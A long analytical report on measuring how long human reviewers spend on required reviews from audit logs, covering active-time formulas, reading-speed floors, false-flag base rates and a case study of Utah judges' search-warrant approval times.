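Cerner, another large supplier and now part of Oracle, has a more generous rule. Rule and colleagues first reported that it counted a minute as active if the user made more than 15 keystrokes or 3 mouse clicks, or moved the mouse more than 1,700 pixels. A *Correction* (2022) to their review added that time also counts as active when logged events are less than 45 seconds apart. Many office monitors are wider than 1,700 pixels, so one sweep of the mouse each minute would be enough for every minute to count as active. In case 304, the 45-second part of the rule alone would credit the caseworker with 43 seconds. Any further active time would depend on mouse and keyboard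 activity that the office's log doesn't contain.

Wang and colleagues used a five-minute cutoff for the trainee doctors, which keeps most silent reading but also keeps a four-minute phone call about something else. They defended the choice by noting that it kept 98.4% of the gaps between events, and that when they varied the cutoff from five to ten minutes, the average daily total had a standard deviation of 28.8 minutes, about 9% of the 5.38-hour average.

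Both arguments are weaker for timing a single review. A few long gaps can contain most of the minutes, so a cutoff that keeps most of the gaps can still discard most of the minutes. In case 304, a 45-second cutoff keeps three of the five gaps but only 43 of the 433 seconds. The researchers tested only longer cutoffs and did not report results for cutoffs of one minute or five seconds, which start to exclude silent reading.

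Arndt and colleagues had better grounds for their 90-second cutoff, which they chose to fit the pauses an observer recorded while doctors carried out tasks. An organisation could do the same by watching a few of its own reviewers read typical documents. It should not borrow the 90 seconds, since a doctor glancing at a medication list pauses for less time than a caseworker reading a full screen of text. The cutoff needs to be at least as long as a careful reader would take to read a full screen, which depends on reading speed.

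It is usually best to report active time at several cutoffs alongside dwell time. If a review looks too short even at full dwell time, the choice of cutoff cannot explain the result, but a review that looks too short only at a five-second cutoff is not yet evidence that anything was wrong with it.

### Vendor-derived and researcher-derived measures

Many organisations never work with raw rows. Their supplier's software calculates time figures and shows managers the totals on a dashboard, typically by week or month. *Measuring Time Clinicians Spend Using EHRs in the Inpatient Setting* found that half of US hospitals use time measures derived from their record systems' data, and that suppliers differ in both the underlying data and the definitions. Of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, 40 used suppliers' measures, 61 used measures the researchers calculated themselves, and one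 used both.

Vendor-derived measures are easier to compare with one another than researcher-derived ones. Of the 40 studies that used vendor-derived measures, 39 had the same definition of active time and the same unit, such as time per day or per patient, as at least one other study. Among the 17 studies that reported researcher-derived record time, Rule and colleagues found only three pairs that matched on both.

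Vendor-derived measures are convenient, but the customer often cannot see how the supplier calculated them. Rule and colleagues list opaque definitions, changes without notice and a lack of validation among the complaints about these measures. Cerner reportedly compared its measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians in five health systems, but the results were still unpublished at the time of the review. Researchers do not always explain their own measures better. Only 34 of the 58 studies that measured active time explained how they defined it, and the proportion was almost the same for vendor-derived and researcher-derived measures.

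A vendor's total may also be too coarse for checking required reviews. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) used an Epic log that supplies hourly totals of the time spent on each activity, which Epic calculates with its five-second rule. An hourly total cannot show that a reviewer opened a letter 50 seconds after her decision, as happened in case 302. The analyst also cannot recalculate the total with a longer cutoff, because it does not include the individual gaps between events.

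Magon, Helkey and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data*, compared the two kinds of measure for primary care doctors and calculated factors for converting between them. A conversion factor can help compare averages from two studies, but it cannot restore the missing time in an individual review. For example, one caseworker might spend 433 seconds on a case, mostly reading without clicking, while another spends 7 seconds, clicking throughout. If both have 7 seconds of active time under the five-second cutoff with long gaps dropped, any factor would convert both figures to the same number.

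### Checking logged time against observation

Because the formulas disagree so much, they should be tested by comparing a log with direct observation of reviewers, but few researchers have done this. Rule and colleagues' review included eight studies that reported validation. Three compared log-based estimates of trainees' working hours with the trainees' own reports or with GPS tracking. Two checked which clinicians had cared for which patients, and two compared time in the record system with clinicians' own estimates, which are often unreliable. Only the study by Sinha and colleagues compared a log with screen recordings.

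That study covered 31 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit at Stanford over 91 clinician-days in June and July 2020. The hospital's system stores recordings of screen sessions for 14 days, so the clinicians could work without an observer beside them. A researcher watched the recordings and noted when each clinician logged in, logged out, or stopped using the mouse and keyboard until the screen locked. The log and the recordings agreed closely on the total time between login and logout, with medians of 61 and 63 minutes a day and a correlation of 0.98.

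Active time agreed much less well. With the capped formula and a one-minute cutoff, the log gave a median of 10 minutes a day, compared with 47 minutes in the recordings. The correlation was 0.72, and each additional logged minute corresponded to 1.9 observed minutes. Multiplying the logged median by 1.9 gives only 19 minutes, so that factor alone does not account for the difference. The observed figure was probably too high, because the researchers subtracted idle time only when it ended in a locked screen. The true figure may therefore lie between the two, but the comparison suggests that a one-minute cutoff can miss a good deal of work. Logged times may still rank clinicians roughly in the right order, which is enough for many studies of workload but not for determining whether a particular review lasted two minutes or eight.

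Other comparisons produced smaller errors, though they usually measured something easier. Arndt and colleagues had a medical student follow 14 family doctors for 63 hours and reported that the results were consistent with the log. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Yan, Husby and colleagues, 2022) compared a log with observers' timings of 101 visits to nine primary care doctors and found differences of less than 0.8 minutes. The log did not record when a doctor entered or left the examination room, so the researchers filled in those times with random values drawn from the observers' records. They also revised their algorithms after examining the visits with the largest discrepancies. Some of the close agreement therefore comes from fitting the method to the same visits used to test it.

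Rule, Chiang and Hribar collected the errors that earlier studies found in log-based time estimates. Estimates of time in the record system per visit ranged from 43% too high to 33% too low, and estimates of appointment length ranged from 29% too high to 14% too low. Sinha and colleagues cite work in eye clinics in which the log came within three minutes of the observed visit length for about four appointments in five. That is accurate enough for planning a clinic's day, but for a review that should take six minutes, a three-minute error is half the expected time.

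A hospital can check its vendor's time figures more cheaply without observing real reviewers. *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* describes how a mental health hospital in Toronto had a research assistant carry out ten scripted workflows over three days on a test copy of its Cerner system. The assistant logged the end of each task in a spreadsheet and recorded the screen. The vendor's figures differed from these timings by 9% to 60%, with the largest differences, on one of the days, for writing notes and reading charts. Ten runs by one person provide little evidence of the typical size of the error, but the test uncovered rules nobody at the hospital knew about. For example, the system counted a patient as "seen" only if the doctor had completed a particular action, which inflated some of the times per patient.

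Newer work tries to observe the gaps between logged events. *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, published in October 2025, trained a model on 111 minutes of simulated work in a practice version of Epic and tested it on 86 minutes of real screen recordings that clinicians had labelled. The model assigned 94% of the recorded time to the right task and detected 90.6% of the changes between tasks. It measured active time less accurately, particularly for writing notes, where little changes on the screen. Shortening the inactivity threshold improved its estimates, and the researchers suggest setting different thresholds for different tasks.

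That helps establish what a reviewer was doing between two log rows. But the method detects activity by comparing successive frames of the recording, so a person reading a motionless page would probably still look inactive. An eye tracker or an observer would be a better check on silent reading.

### Errors that remain after the calculation

Some errors remain whichever cutoff the analyst chooses, partly because a log shows when a person opened a document but often not when they stopped reading it. This doesn't affect case 304, where the session ends with the confirmation. But a caseworker might open a letter at 16:50, read it for four minutes, shut her laptop, and confirm the refusal at nine the next morning. If the analyst drops long gaps, the caseworker's recorded reading time for the letter is zero. If the analyst caps gaps at five minutes, it is 300 seconds, the same as for a colleague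 who opened the letter and left immediately.

Using the logout time instead brings in idle time. The workstations in the study by Sinha and colleagues locked after 5 to 15 minutes without activity, and the idle time before a lock made up 24% of all recorded time. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (2026) avoids this by timing doctors only while they are using the text editor and leaving out everything after the last keystroke. That suits measuring writing time, but it would be a poor way to time reviews of AI-written notes, because a doctor who reads a whole draft and signs it without changes might never press a key.

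Reading time is also hard to reconstruct from logs when several windows are open. The convention credits time to the last document the reviewer touched, so the letter in case 304 gets three seconds. If the viewer replaces one document with another, the caseworker could have spent at most three seconds reading the letter on that screen, whatever the cutoff. If she could leave the letter open beside the file, she may have read it during the final five minutes. The analyst should check which way the viewer works before reporting the three seconds as a finding.

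Audit logs don't record phone calls or reading on paper, but they normally record printing. If caseworker 12 printed the letter before confirming the refusal, the analyst should treat her screen time as an incomplete measure of her reading time.

Sessions can also break off partway. At the hospital Sinha and colleagues studied, logging in at a second workstation ended the session at the first. A reviewer who reads a file at one desk, then reopens it at another to record her decision, may appear to have decided within seconds. The analyst avoids this by joining sessions by the same person on the same case, even if the login or computer changed. Phone and tablet use may be missing altogether, since the log Sinha and colleagues tested did not cover the mobile apps.

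Finally, the meaning of the figures can change when the supplier updates its software. If a new version stops logging scrolls, every reviewer's recorded active time will drop on the same day, even though nobody has started reading less carefully. The analyst should therefore look for sudden shifts across all reviewers, and keep the raw rows so that old figures can be recalculated under the same rules. Staff can also repeat the Toronto hospital's scripted workflows after each upgrade and compare the results.

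## Deciding how much time a review needs

Caseworker 12 spent 370 seconds on case 301, from opening the file to confirming the refusal. To judge whether that was long enough, the analyst needs a time floor, the shortest time in which a person could plausibly review the item. The floor can come from research on reading speed, timed reviews by experts, the reviewer's own earlier work, colleagues' times on similar items, or a statistical split of all the times into quick clicks and real attempts. The choice of method can change whether a review counts as long enough.

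### Reading speed

Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?*, a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The file and letter in the benefits office total 1,450 words, which would take an average reader about 366 seconds. Caseworker 12 had four seconds more than that in case 301.

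An average reading time makes a poor floor because roughly half of all careful readers are faster. Someone who reads 300 words a minute finishes the same pages in 290 seconds and would wrongly appear negligent if the floor were 366. To flag only reviews that hardly anyone could have carried out, the analyst needs to base the floor on a much higher speed. One option is 650 words a minute, at which the 1,450 words take 134 seconds. The reading researcher Ronald Carver gave that rate for scanning a text to find particular words, and 450 for skimming for ideas. Brysbaert found evidence for a difference between reading and scanning, but not for Carver's full range of speeds. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a study of search warrants in Utah, compared judges' times with several speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute.

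Eye movements also limit reading speed. Readers take in text during brief stops, about four a second, and see seven or eight letters clearly at each one. At seven letters a stop, that makes 1,680 letters a minute, or about 280 words. Nobody can greatly exceed this without skipping words. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016), in *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, concluded that readers are unlikely to double or triple their speed from around 250 words a minute and still understand the text as well. Above 1,000 words a minute, understanding suffers severely.

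Case 304 produces different verdicts depending on which time the analyst uses:

| Measure in case 304 | Time | Implied words per minute | Floor at 238 a minute | Floor at 650 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole case, dwell time | 433 s | 201 | pass (366 s) | pass (134 s) |
| Whole case, active time with a 45-second cutoff | 43 s | 2,023 | fail (366 s) | fail (134 s) |
| Medical letter alone | 3 s | 5,000 | fail (63 s) | fail (23 s) |

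The unexplained gaps of 90 and 300 seconds could change the conclusion about the whole case, but not the conclusion about the letter, unless the caseworker had another way to read it, such as a printout.

Testing the time spent on each document is more reliable than testing the total for a case, because a long gap anywhere in the case can push the total above the minimum, even if the reviewer spent the gap on the telephone. If the rule requires review of several documents, the analyst should set a minimum time for each and report the totals separately.

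Meeting the minimum reading time does not show that a review was adequate, because reviewers also have to compare documents and decide. Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of studying for facts, and most participants in the studies he kept were university students. He describes two older tests in which students had to find an out-of-place word in paragraphs of fairly difficult text. They read 212 words a minute in one and 154 or fewer in the other. At 154, the caseworker's 1,450 words would take more than nine minutes. A manager planning workloads should allow for such speeds and for staff who read slowly, while an analyst looking for impossible reviews should use the fast end of the range.

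Experiments only partly support reviewers who say that skimming is enough. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, gave 32 students texts of about 3,000 words and only enough time to read half. Students who skimmed the whole text remembered its important ideas better than students who read half of it at normal speed, but they did no better on minor details or on inferences from the text. In a second experiment, skimming was no better than reading half of every paragraph. Skimmers also spent more time on earlier pages, the tops of pages and the beginnings of paragraphs.

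Required reviews often depend on the kind of detail that people miss when they skim. If the last paragraph of the doctor's letter says that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes, a skimmer may learn only that the claimant has a bad back. However, the experiments tested memory, and a caseworker can look back at the letter while deciding, so a skimming reviewer would probably miss less than the experiments suggest.

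### Timing experts, colleagues and the reviewer's own past

An organisation can time its own reviews instead of relying on reading speeds measured elsewhere. It might ask experienced caseworkers to review 30 old refusals exactly as the rule prescribes, record how long each one takes, and set the minimum review time close to that of the fastest correct review. These times include the thinking and cross-checking that reading speeds leave out. However, the exercise takes staff time, and people may read differently when observed.

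When an organisation sets a minimum review time by timing reviewers, the result depends heavily on whom it times. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases in which a court may rule against a party who never responded. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on such a case. The paper's experiment gave less experienced participants a limit of ten minutes, based on the average times in a pilot study. Typical staff would fall short of a minimum based on the pilot. Using staff times instead would assume that their present habits are adequate, but four minutes may not be the time the cases need.

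*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on human and machine roles in software, sets the standard at the time a competent reviewer needs, and proposes testing competence by having reviewers do the task without a machine's help. It argues that a decision should not be in a queue for human approval if less time than that is available. Experts whose times are used to set a minimum should pass a similar test first. Otherwise, the organisation may base the minimum on experienced reviewers who approve decisions without properly checking them.

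Comparing reviewers with their own past removes many differences between people. Suppose caseworker 15 took about five minutes over medical refusals in March and 50 seconds in October. Her reading speed and mouse use are unlikely to have changed that much, so the drop needs another explanation. There may be a good one, such as a new summary screen or six months of practice. The method cannot detect someone who has rubber-stamped from the first day. It also misses a gradual decline if the baseline is updated over time, so the analyst should fix the baseline at a period when the workload was normal.

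Comparing colleagues is useful because they use the same software and read the same kinds of document. Educational researchers make a similar comparison between people answering the same test question. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* describes a "normative threshold", where researchers treat an answer as a guess if it took less than a set share of the average time for that question, such as 10, 15 or 20%. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a more cautious version by Wise and Gao, which uses 10% of the average or ten seconds, whichever is lower.

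A ten-second cap may suit a short question, but it is lenient for a six-minute review. If colleagues average 400 seconds on files like case 304, a 10% threshold is 40 seconds, and the caseworker's 43 seconds of active time would just pass. With the ten-second cap, an 11-second review would also pass. If colleagues spend 60 seconds on the letter, its threshold is six seconds, and her three seconds fail.

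Colleagues' average review time is a misleading standard if the whole office rubber-stamps, because a low average also lowers the threshold. A few windows left open overnight can raise the average, so researchers often trim extreme times, and an analyst can use the median. The cases must also be comparable, since a caseworker who handles only withdrawn claims will be faster than one who handles disputed medical evidence.

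### Quick guesses and real attempts

Researchers in educational testing have the longest experience of telling quick clicks from real work. Many tests have no consequences for the people who take them, and some of those people guess. Wise and Kong proposed a measure of this in 2005, called response-time effort. It starts from a threshold for each question, below which a person could not have read the question and tried to solve it. The measure is then a simple proportion:

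response-time effort = answers given at or above the question's threshold ÷ all questions

A student who takes at least the threshold time on 44 of 50 questions has a response-time effort of 0.88. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) describes a common convention that counts test-takers as engaged only if this figure is above 0.9, because more guessing than that considerably distorts the estimate of their ability.

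The results depend on the time thresholds used to separate guesses from real attempts. The simplest method uses one threshold for all questions, as in PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, but it ignores how much reading each question requires. Researchers can set longer thresholds for longer questions. They can also plot the response times for each question, look for one hump of guesses and another of real attempts, and put the threshold at the low point between them. Mixture models do this by fitting two overlapping distributions to the times.

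An analyst could plot review times the same way. Suppose that of 1,000 confirmations of refusals of similar length, 150 cluster around ten seconds, 850 cluster around five minutes, and almost none fall near one minute. A one-minute minimum would separate the two groups without any assumption about reading speed.

Welling and colleagues point out that the two humps do not always appear in real data, particularly for questions that people can solve quickly when they try. Analysts who choose the threshold by eye tend to set it too high and so flag people who did make an effort, and two analysts may choose different thresholds. Mixture models need large samples and assumptions about the shape of the distributions, and the calculation sometimes fails to converge. The analyst also has to find out what kinds of reviews are in the short hump, because the 150 ten-second confirmations might all be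 duplicates.

*How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* explains how test researchers can check a time threshold against the answers. On a question with four options, people who answer faster than the threshold should be correct about a quarter of the time, as if by chance, and people who take longer should be correct clearly more often. A review has no chance score, but an organisation can plant known errors among real items and see whether reviews shorter than the minimum time catch any of them.

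To apply the measure to reviewers, the analyst treats each item under review like a test question and gives it its own floor, for example its word count divided by 650 words a minute. The caseworker's score is then the share of refusals on which she spent at least that long. Usually only one person reviews a given refusal, whereas hundreds answer the same test question, so the analyst has to build the comparison from groups of similar cases. The 0.9 convention does not carry over to reviewers. Test researchers can tolerate a few guesses because they want an estimate of ability, but careful reviews of other claims do not help a claimant whose letter nobody read.

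It is better to keep the flag on the individual item. In a simulation, Welling and colleagues found that adjusting for each test-taker's overall effort was not enough to remove the distortion from guessing. Treating the individual guesses as missing answers worked much better.

### Fast experts

The main objection to any minimum review time is that good reviewers are fast. They know which parts of a form never vary, go straight to the paragraph that matters, and can quickly tell an easy case from a hard one. This objection has some merit. The Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find* reports that the most effective "speed readers" are skimmers who already know the subject well.

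The analyst can partly answer the objection by counting only the words that vary from case to case. If 500 of the 1,200 words in the claimant's file are printed form text, the file and letter together have 950 words left to count. Reading them takes 240 seconds at 238 words a minute and 88 seconds at 650. A review of 100 seconds, which failed the old floor of 134, now passes. A review of 43 seconds still fails, and so does the three-second review of the letter, which contains no form text. The floor should also apply only to confirmations, because a caseworker can send a refusal back as soon as she finds one fatal mistake but has to check everything to confirm it.

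Skill and neglect also produce different patterns of review times across many cases. The table below uses invented figures to show two caseworkers' typical times on 100 refusals each, with the same mix of cases.

| Kind of refusal | Number of cases | Words to read | Caseworker 12 | Caseworker 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant never returned the form | 70 | 150 | 15 s | 100 s |
| Routine medical refusal | 20 | 1,450 | 180 s | 110 s |
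| Disputed medical evidence | 10 | 3,000 | 600 s | 120 s |
| Average over all 100 cases | | | 107 s | 104 s |

The two caseworkers' average times are almost equal, so a manager can't tell from the averages that they work differently. Caseworker 12 finishes the simple cases in seconds and spends ten minutes on the disputed ones. Caseworker 21 spends nearly the same time on every case, which works out at 1,500 words a minute on the disputed ones. Caseworker 12's pattern is what expertise should look like. Duggan and Payne describe an earlier experiment in which people had 15 minutes with four texts about the human heart. Those who knew more about the subject spent more of their time on the advanced texts, although only the content showed that they were harder.

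Length is easier to measure than difficulty, but both affect how much time a review needs. Signs of difficulty include conflicting documents, an earlier appeal, or disagreement between two experts. If a reviewer's time does not vary with length or any of these signs, experience is unlikely to explain the pattern. A small sample or a log full of interruptions can hide a real relationship, so the analyst needs many cases of each kind.

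An operator's decisions also help show whether they are reviewing. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, but a small number of cases can't establish this. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer of 50 cases has a 61% chance of finding nothing to correct. Over 1,000 cases, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, so a record with no corrections is very hard to defend.

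An expert may see from the first page that a claimant lives abroad and does not qualify. She still breaks the rule if she skips the medical letter, but it may be better to exempt such cases.

### Why a flag is not proof

Suppose a test flags 80% of nominal reviews and, by mistake, 5% of genuine ones. Most people would expect a flag from such a test to be right nearly every time. In fact it depends on how common nominal reviews are, as the figures for 1,000 reviews show:

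| | 10% of reviews are nominal | 2% of reviews are nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal reviews | 100 | 20 |
| Nominal reviews flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Genuine reviews | 900 | 980 |
| Genuine reviews flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80 of 125, or 64% | 16 of 65, or 25% |

In an office where 2% of reviews are nominal, three flags in four fall on people who did their job. The test is the same in both columns. Genuine reviews are simply so numerous in the second that 5% of them outnumber the nominal reviews that the test catches. In general, if p is the share of reviews that are nominal, s the share of nominal reviews that the test flags, and f the share of genuine reviews that it flags:

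share of flags that are right = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

A second test helps if its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. If the two tests had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, 84% of the reviews that failed both would be nominal, even in the office where only 2% of all reviews are nominal. But tests on the same log rarely make unrelated mistakes. For example, a caseworker who does a real review on paper will fail the time floor and may fail the coverage test for the same reason.

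Repeated flags against one person can also be false. In an office of 20 caseworkers with equal workloads, one who prints every file and reads it at her desk could account for the entire 5% of false flags. Almost all her reviews would be flagged, so her record would look like the strongest evidence of inadequate review in the office.

### Judging a process and judging a person

The same error rates do much less harm when the question is about the office as a whole. If q is the share of all reviews that the test flags, the analyst can estimate the share that are nominal:

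p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

With 12.5% of reviews flagged, the estimated share of nominal reviews is 0.075 ÷ 0.75, or 10%. With 6.5% flagged, it is 2%. The analyst can make this estimate without knowing which flags are right, but needs reliable values for s and f. The estimate is sensitive to both when few reviews are nominal. If the test really flags 6% of genuine reviews instead of 5%, the estimate of 2% falls to 0.7%. The analyst can find f by running the test on the experts' timed reviews, but s is harder to find because people do not volunteer reviews that they know to be nominal.

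The log is therefore good enough to judge a process when the shortfall is large or when it follows a change, such as a doubled workload. Sometimes the floor alone is enough, because it supplies the time per item in Naito's condition for substantive review. Reviewing 250 refusals a day at even 134 seconds each would take 33,500 seconds, but an eight-hour day has only 28,800, so it would be unfair to blame individual caseworkers for short reviews.

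A finding against a person needs evidence about particular items that holds up after the analyst has considered innocent explanations. A total slightly below a floor is too weak, as is a high rank in a list of fast reviewers. A required letter that was on the screen for three seconds, with no printout and no other way to read it, is much stronger evidence, especially if the same thing happened in many cases and colleagues with the same workload read theirs. In case 304, the analyst should also ask caseworker 12 how she read the letter before making a finding against her.

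## What logs showed about warrants, insurance denials and ballot signatures

Critics have used logs in three real disputes much as the analyst used the record of case 304. The disputes concern judges in Utah who approve search warrants, doctors at the insurer Cigna who sign denials of payment, and election workers in Arizona who compare signatures on ballot envelopes. In each dispute, critics argued that the recorded times were too short for the required review.

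### Four timestamps in Utah

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home. The judge must find probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Only the police present their case, and the person they want to search normally does not know about the application, so the judge's reading of it is the main check before the search.

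In Utah, an officer applies for a warrant by filling in a template on a system called e-Warrants. The system alerts the judge on call by text or email, and the judge opens the officer's sworn affidavit and approves or denies the request. For each application, the system records to the second when the officer submitted it, when the judge first opened it, when the judge decided, and when the officer served the warrant.

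The most valuable timestamp is the time of first opening, as two rounds of press coverage show. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Getting a warrant should be harder than it is* (2018) used data that ran from submission to approval. Of 8,400 warrants, judges had approved about two dozen in under a minute and more than half in under ten minutes. Later that year, the newspaper's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* used records that included the first opening. It reported that judges had approved nearly 60% of some 9,400 warrants within three minutes of opening them, and 3% within 30 seconds. Libertas Institute, the Utah think tank that had requested the newer records, counted 13% approved in under a minute in one year's data. The figures probably differ mainly because the earlier ones measured approval latency and the later ones dwell time, not because judges sped up.

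On 28 March 2017, Utah began recording when a judge first opened each warrant application. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, the law professors Miguel de Figueiredo and Dane Thorley and the linguist Brett Hashimoto analysed 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between that date and January 2020. They know of no other state that keeps this timestamp. Thorley suggested in *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), an episode of Harvard Law School's podcast Proof Over Precedent, that Utah may have added it by accident. The state at first refused the researchers' request for the records and released them only after an appeal.

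### Half the reviews took about three minutes or less

The table gives the time from first opening to decision, in minutes and seconds. The last column leaves out 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean without extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
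| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

The means are much higher than the medians because some judges opened an application and came back to it much later. The longest recorded review time was about 126 days. With the 17 extreme cases included, the mean for all applications is 22:45.

In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the Utah judiciary said that the researchers had ignored its warnings about their methods and about inaccuracies in the data. It also said that, by its own count, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. KSL did not specify the inaccuracies. An average of 12 minutes falls between the study's two means and is compatible with a median of three minutes, since a handful of applications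 left open over a weekend would be enough to raise the average that far.

Judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one, even though a denial needs only one fatal flaw. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve applications and do so quickly if nothing looks unusual. Part of the gap may also exist because judges must give a reason for a denial, and the recorded time includes writing it.

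The study's approval rates, 93% at first submission and 98% eventually, exclude applications that officers withdrew. Máximo Langer points out in a review for Jotwell, an online law journal, that including them lowers the rates to 89.9% and 97.0%. High rates do not by themselves show rubber-stamping, because officers learn what judges will accept and have little reason to submit anything weaker. Differences between judges are more informative. Some judges approved nearly everything they received, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. The fastest judges in one district took about a tenth as long as the slowest. Either the strict judges were refusing sound applications or the lenient ones were approving weak ones, unless the two groups received different applications. They may well have, because officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a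 more favourable judge came on shift.

### Did the judges read the applications?

The researchers conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full. The evidence only partly supports this claim.

The median approved affidavit has 979 words. Reading it in the median approval time of 170 seconds takes a speed of about 346 words a minute. This is faster than most adults read, but well below the floor of 650. It is also the speed needed to read everything, including the parts that never change. Each affidavit contains about 188 words of standard form, and a section that the podcast's participants call the "hero statement", in which the officer lists his training and experience. The researchers used a language model to isolate the facts of each case. The median affidavit has only 465 words of facts, which an average reader finishes in just under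 two minutes. A judge who went straight to the facts therefore had time to read them at the median, with about 50 seconds left for thinking and clicking. (The model tended to miss some of the facts, so the true count is probably a little higher.)

The study's other main argument is that judges did not spend longer on longer applications. The correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When only the words devoted to facts were counted, it was 0.066. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that such a weak link suggests judges read the applications perfunctorily.

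The figure probably proves less than it seems to. A correlation of this kind is very sensitive to extreme values, and the approvals that stayed in the data included one that lasted 43 hours. If a judge opens a short application and then goes to dinner, that one row can hide the pattern in hundreds of others. The researchers' own breakdown by type of crime, which uses medians, looks quite different:

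| Type of crime | Median words | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |

The last column is the first figure divided by the second, and it stays within a fairly narrow range. Judges spent longer on the kinds of application that run longer. The researchers also used a regression to separate the effect of length from those of the judge, the court, the time of day and the type of warrant. In that analysis, every extra 600 words added about a minute of review time, which is only enough time to scan the added text.

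### Checking the judges' explanations

When the researchers showed early results to judges and lawyers, they heard several innocent explanations, and they tested the ones the data allowed.

| Approvals counted | Median time |
|---|---|
| All approvals | 2:50 |
| Without drink-driving warrants | 3:11 |
| Without near-copies of other affidavits | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |

Drink-driving warrants let police draw a suspect's blood. The affidavits are nearly identical, and judges have to hurry because the alcohol is leaving the suspect's body. Judges approved these warrants in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds, but excluding them raises the overall median by only 21 seconds.

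Officers who ask to search many places while investigating one crime may submit nearly identical affidavits. Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that police sometimes send as many as 70 with only a sentence or two changed, and that he skips to the new part. To test whether such copies explained the fast approvals, the researchers compared every approved affidavit with every other, about 900 million comparisons in all. They gave each pair a Jaccard score, the share of content that the two texts have in common, and removed every affidavit that scored 0.90 or more against any other. This removed nearly half of the approvals, including the first of each series, which the judge would have had to read properly. If copies explained the speed, the median review time should have risen, but it fell by 12 seconds, apparently because the removed affidavits were longer than average.

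Resubmissions are applications that a judge has already seen and sent back, so a second look can be short, but there are too few of them to change the result.

The data cannot test some other explanations. A judge may stop reading once the facts seem sufficient. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the pattern, because a later paragraph can undermine an earlier one or contain a request for a search that the facts do not justify. An officer may also have telephoned the judge first, as Shaughnessy said, and the judge would then have known the story before opening the file. The researchers' interviews suggest that such calls are fairly rare, but the timestamps do not record them.

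A software fault may also explain some of the short review times. Some judges reported that the system logged them out in the middle of a review and made them log in again. If the clock restarted at that point, a long review would look short. The researchers found no sign of this, but acknowledge that their version of the data would probably not show it. Opening a test application, interrupting the review and reopening it would show whether the clock restarts.

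### Approvals in under a minute

The evidence of inadequate review is much stronger for the quickest approvals. After leaving out drink-driving warrants and resubmissions, the researchers had 1,863 applications that judges had approved within a minute of opening them. The median review in this group took 43 seconds and the median affidavit had 1,008 words, which implies a reading speed of about 1,400 words a minute. Even a judge who read only the facts, a median of 438 words, would have needed to read about 610 words a minute, with no time left to decide. Roughly half of the affidavits had a near-copy somewhere in the data, so the judge may have known some of them already, but the rest had no near-copy.

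The researchers read 40 of these applications, chosen at random. Some were short enough to explain the speed. Others were not:

- One contained nearly 2,700 words of closely packed facts in support of a night-time raid in which officers could enter without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds.
- Another asked to search a phone for evidence of drug offences. The officer had apparently filled in the wrong fields, and the judge approved it in 39 seconds. The warrant that came out named no owner and allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector.

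The second mistake probably did no harm, but a judge who read the finished warrant would likely have noticed it. The researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved applications from the whole set. Most were justified, but a few had very thin grounds. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show.

Judges' own threshold for too short a review seems to roughly match the data. De Figueiredo said on the podcast that the judges he and his colleagues spoke to disagreed about whether three minutes is enough for a typical warrant, but nearly all were concerned about reviews of under a minute.

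### The courts' replies and what has changed

Court officials have argued for years that review time is the wrong measure. Michael Drechsel, then an assistant state court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune in 2019 that the question is whether judges approve searches without probable cause, and that the courts had seen no evidence that they do. Steven Burton of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers responded that a judge who approves a sound application without reading it is right only by chance.

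Drechsel's point is serious, and the researchers cannot fully answer it. They say they do not know how long a review should take or what share of applications deserve approval. They also could not compare good applications with bad ones, because the state keeps the text only of those that judges approved.

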